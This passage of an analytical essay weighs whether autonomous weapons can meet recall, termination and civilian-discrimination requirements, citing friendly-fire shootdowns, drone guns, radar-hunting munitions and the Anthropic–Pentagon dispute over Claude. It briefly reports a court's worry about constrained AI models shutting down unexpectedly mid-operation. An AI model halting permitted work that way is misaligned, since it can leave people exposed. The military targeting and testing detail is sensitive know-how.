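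As a safeguard, commanders then kept launchers on standby so that the system could track targets but not fire until someone had taken a second look. Some days later, radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed the F/A-18.

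An Army board later recommended a reprimand because the officer had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The weapon had a working abort function but nobody used it, so a test that checked only whether the function worked would have missed the problem.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which helps only if they have time to use it. People need about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, according to the research ARI cites, and their understanding keeps improving noticeably until about seven. ARI therefore wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, but it would exempt defences that must respond faster, including the systems most like Patriot.

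Patriot's software has changed since 2003, so its error rate then is a poor guide to its current one. But air defenses still sometimes hit friendly aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the second missile fell into the water. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Navy investigators found several mistakes in quick succession, as well as hurried training and equipment failures that went back a long way. Their emphasis on mistakes and training suggests that more human involvement alone would not have been enough to prevent the shootdown.

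A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles far from land and from other aircraft probably meets all three requirements, so the claim that no current system meets them is too strong if taken literally.

### Guns against drones, and munitions against radars

The US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog in July 2026. It detects and tracks drones and automatically aims a firearm at them, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. JURIST does not specify who fires. If a marine has to approve firing at each drone, Bullfrog is an aiming aid rather than an autonomous weapon, so it cannot show that a current autonomous weapon meets all three requirements.

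If the software fires the gun by itself, a marine standing nearby can still switch it off without a long radio link. But nobody can recall bullets already fired, and a gun that fires ten rounds a second would fire 20 more if an operator took two seconds to react. Bullets that miss the drone could also land in a town if the base is on the edge of one. Engineers can physically block a fixed gun from pointing towards the houses, which is much more dependable than a boundary that a flying weapon has to find by navigation.

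Loitering munitions that attack only radars, such as the Israeli Harpy, are harder to judge. Radar signals are distinctive, and these weapons never have to classify a person. But they search for targets far from their crews, where an enemy can jam the link, and their sensors can't detect a family living next to the radar. Munitions that attack only tanks are just as hard to recall, and their targets are harder to recognize.

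| System | Recall | Force termination | Combatant discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship or base missile defence | Crew can hold fire if they have a few seconds | Some interceptors accept an abort order in flight, but debris still falls | Largely avoided by targeting missiles, though friendly aircraft are at risk |
| Bullfrog, if it fires by itself | Crew nearby can hold fire | Firing can stop quickly, but bullets in the air carry on | Largely avoided by targeting drones |
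| Radar-only munition | Only while the link works | A timer can end the search, but there is no public failure rate | Largely avoided, except for civilian radars and people nearby |
| Tank-only munition | Only while the link works | As for the radar-only munition | Partly avoided, but wrecks, ambulances and surrendering crews remain |

All four do better at the requirement to tell combatants from civilians because they don't search for people. Missile defences and Bullfrog also do well on the other two requirements because they stay beside their crews. Neither advantage applies to a munition that searches a town for fighters. The success of missile defences is a good argument for allowing similar weapons, but it is little evidence that software can select human targets safely.

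### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, used missile defence as an example in a dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on the right to make "any lawful use" of it.

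Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", that without proper oversight such weapons can't exercise the judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails don't exist yet. WBUR (2026) quoted him as saying that AI models have a "basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved. But he does not oppose such weapons in principle, and thinks they may prove critical to national defence. He says Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept.

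Michael asked what would happen if the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He argued that an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would happen in space, against a missile that was already attacking. He also gave the example of a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he recalls that Anthropic offered one exception for the missile and another for a drone swarm. He rejected this approach because he couldn't predict every use of AI for the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account.

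Michael's missile and laser examples are persuasive, but they are among the easiest cases because neither weapon targets people, so they don't address Amodei's worry about weapons that do. Senior Pentagon officials denied any such intention, according to The Nation (2026). Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, points out that a Pentagon memo in January 2026 apparently dropped the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

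The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which cut it off from defence work, and the company sued. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one version of the designation as unlawful retaliation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld another version by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse thought the court would probably agree, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (20 November 2026).

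The appeals court considered whether the Pentagon had acted reasonably, not whether AI is ready to select targets. But its majority raised a real engineering concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. A weapon that stops when it shouldn't can also get people killed, which is why the American rocket rules count false terminations as failures.

Both sides have interests. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation before a planned stock-market listing. A company that accepts such losses probably means what it says, although a reputation for caution may also help it sell to other customers. Michael's job is to get new technology into military use, and he wants suppliers who will not withdraw halfway through.

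Amodei's statement is limited as evidence about drones because it contains no error rates and concerns very large models such as Claude. A munition's own computer runs a small image detector, and a small munition would have to consult a model of Claude's size over a link that a jammer can cut. Large models are more likely to help plan attacks or coordinate groups of drones from elsewhere. Their unreliability would be a good reason to keep them out of those jobs, but it doesn't show how often a small detector mistakes a farmer for a soldier.

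Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, thinks Anthropic does not go far enough. If its models are too unreliable to select targets alone, she argues, they are also too unreliable to recommend targets to people, who tend to accept a machine's suggestions. Claude was already widely used for military planning and intelligence when Amodei wrote. Khlaaf's argument is strong where operators have a few seconds to decide and approve nearly everything, but weaker where analysts have hours and other sources to check, because they can catch many of the model's mistakes.

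### Engineers on generative AI

Cummings, who teaches at George Mason University, wants governments to prohibit generative AI from controlling or guiding any weapon until developers have real-world test sites and can predict when a model will hallucinate, or make something up. She doubts that human supervision would be enough in the meantime, because operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure become overloaded and may then follow the machine without question.

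Some of her evidence is old. Much of it concerns GPT-4, which planned tasks successfully in only about 12% of attempts in one experiment she cites. Models have improved greatly since then, so this figure doesn't show what they can do today. She also objects that neural networks give different outputs for the same input. That is often true of chatbots, which usually generate words partly at random, but a trained image detector normally gives the same output for the same picture.

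Her demand for predictable errors is easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on how many errors there are. If a detector went wrong mostly in low sun, an army could avoid using it at dusk, but it couldn't plan around errors that came without warning, even if the average error rate were low.

Self-driving cars provide some of the best evidence for this concern, since their makers must report crashes to the US government. According to Cummings, missed objects caused about 10% of the crashes in that data, and detections of objects that weren't there caused about twice as many. In a typical false-detection crash, the car brakes hard for nothing and the driver behind runs into it. Researchers disagree about what causes the false detections, but have suggested shadows, low sun and partly hidden objects. Shadows and partly hidden objects are also common on battlefields, where a false detection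 could start an attack.

In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) prefers strict testing and governance to outright bans on AI-enabled weapons. The US Office of Naval Research partly funded the paper, and she was advising a privacy committee at Palantir, a military software company, when a conference accepted it. These ties make it hard to dismiss her as an opponent of military technology. Her field would gain from the research programme and test sites she recommends, but that doesn't make them a bad idea.

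Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, agrees with her about the most powerful chatbots. In remarks reprinted by Marcus in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*, he calls it "ludicrous even to suggest" putting any current large language model in a fully autonomous lethal weapon.

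### Those who say the technology is ready

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drone maker who described the test near Bakhmut, as saying of his quadcopters, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Being able to find and kill everything in an area does not mean a drone can spare civilians or obey a recall order.

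Anthropic's rivals Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Michael. This doesn't show that they think their models are ready for autonomous weapons, because a company can agree to any lawful use and leave the customer to judge which uses are safe. Even Michael, who has reason to be optimistic, said of military autonomy that "someday it'll be real" and that early versions are starting to appear.

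Another defence of autonomy is that human control was never very good. Cummings quotes Elbaum and Panter, who argue in Foreign Affairs that it is often "more nominal than real". The F/A-18 shootdown supports them, since the officer in charge gave an order without realising that it would fire a missile. But removing him would not have corrected the false radar track, and the better remedy was a system in which "ready" was not a command to fire.

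### What evidence would close the gaps

The missing figure for recall is how often an abort order reaches a weapon and takes effect under realistic jamming. To show a success rate above 99% with 95% confidence, testers would need 299 independent attempts without a failure, including attempts during low dives and against hidden jammers. A drone with no receiver, such as the one that crashed in Zaporizhzhia, could not pass such a test unless its makers added an antenna.

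Force termination has no agreed failure limit and no published results. As with false alarms, showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and testers would have to check that each warhead was harmless afterwards. They would also have to test the crew. Based on the Patriot case, one way would be to give operators ambiguous orders, false tracks and very little time, and count how often they stop a wrong attack.

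The gap in evidence is widest for telling combatants from civilians, because those tests are the largest and the hardest to score. Developers would also have to show that they can predict when the software is likely to fail, as Cummings demands. Weapons that attack only objects need less evidence. Their makers would have to publish how often the weapons confuse military radars or tanks with civilian objects, and armies would have to show that they can keep civilians out of the search area.

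Separate tests would still miss failures that happen together. Suppose the abort link, the on-board stopping rule and the target classifier each fail in 5% of 10,000 missions. If the failures are unrelated, all three happen together in about one mission. If the same conditions cause all three, they happen together in 500. An army could find out which case is closer to the truth by flying unarmed munitions over actors dressed as soldiers and civilians. The test would include a running jammer, decoys on the ground and abort orders sent during the dives.
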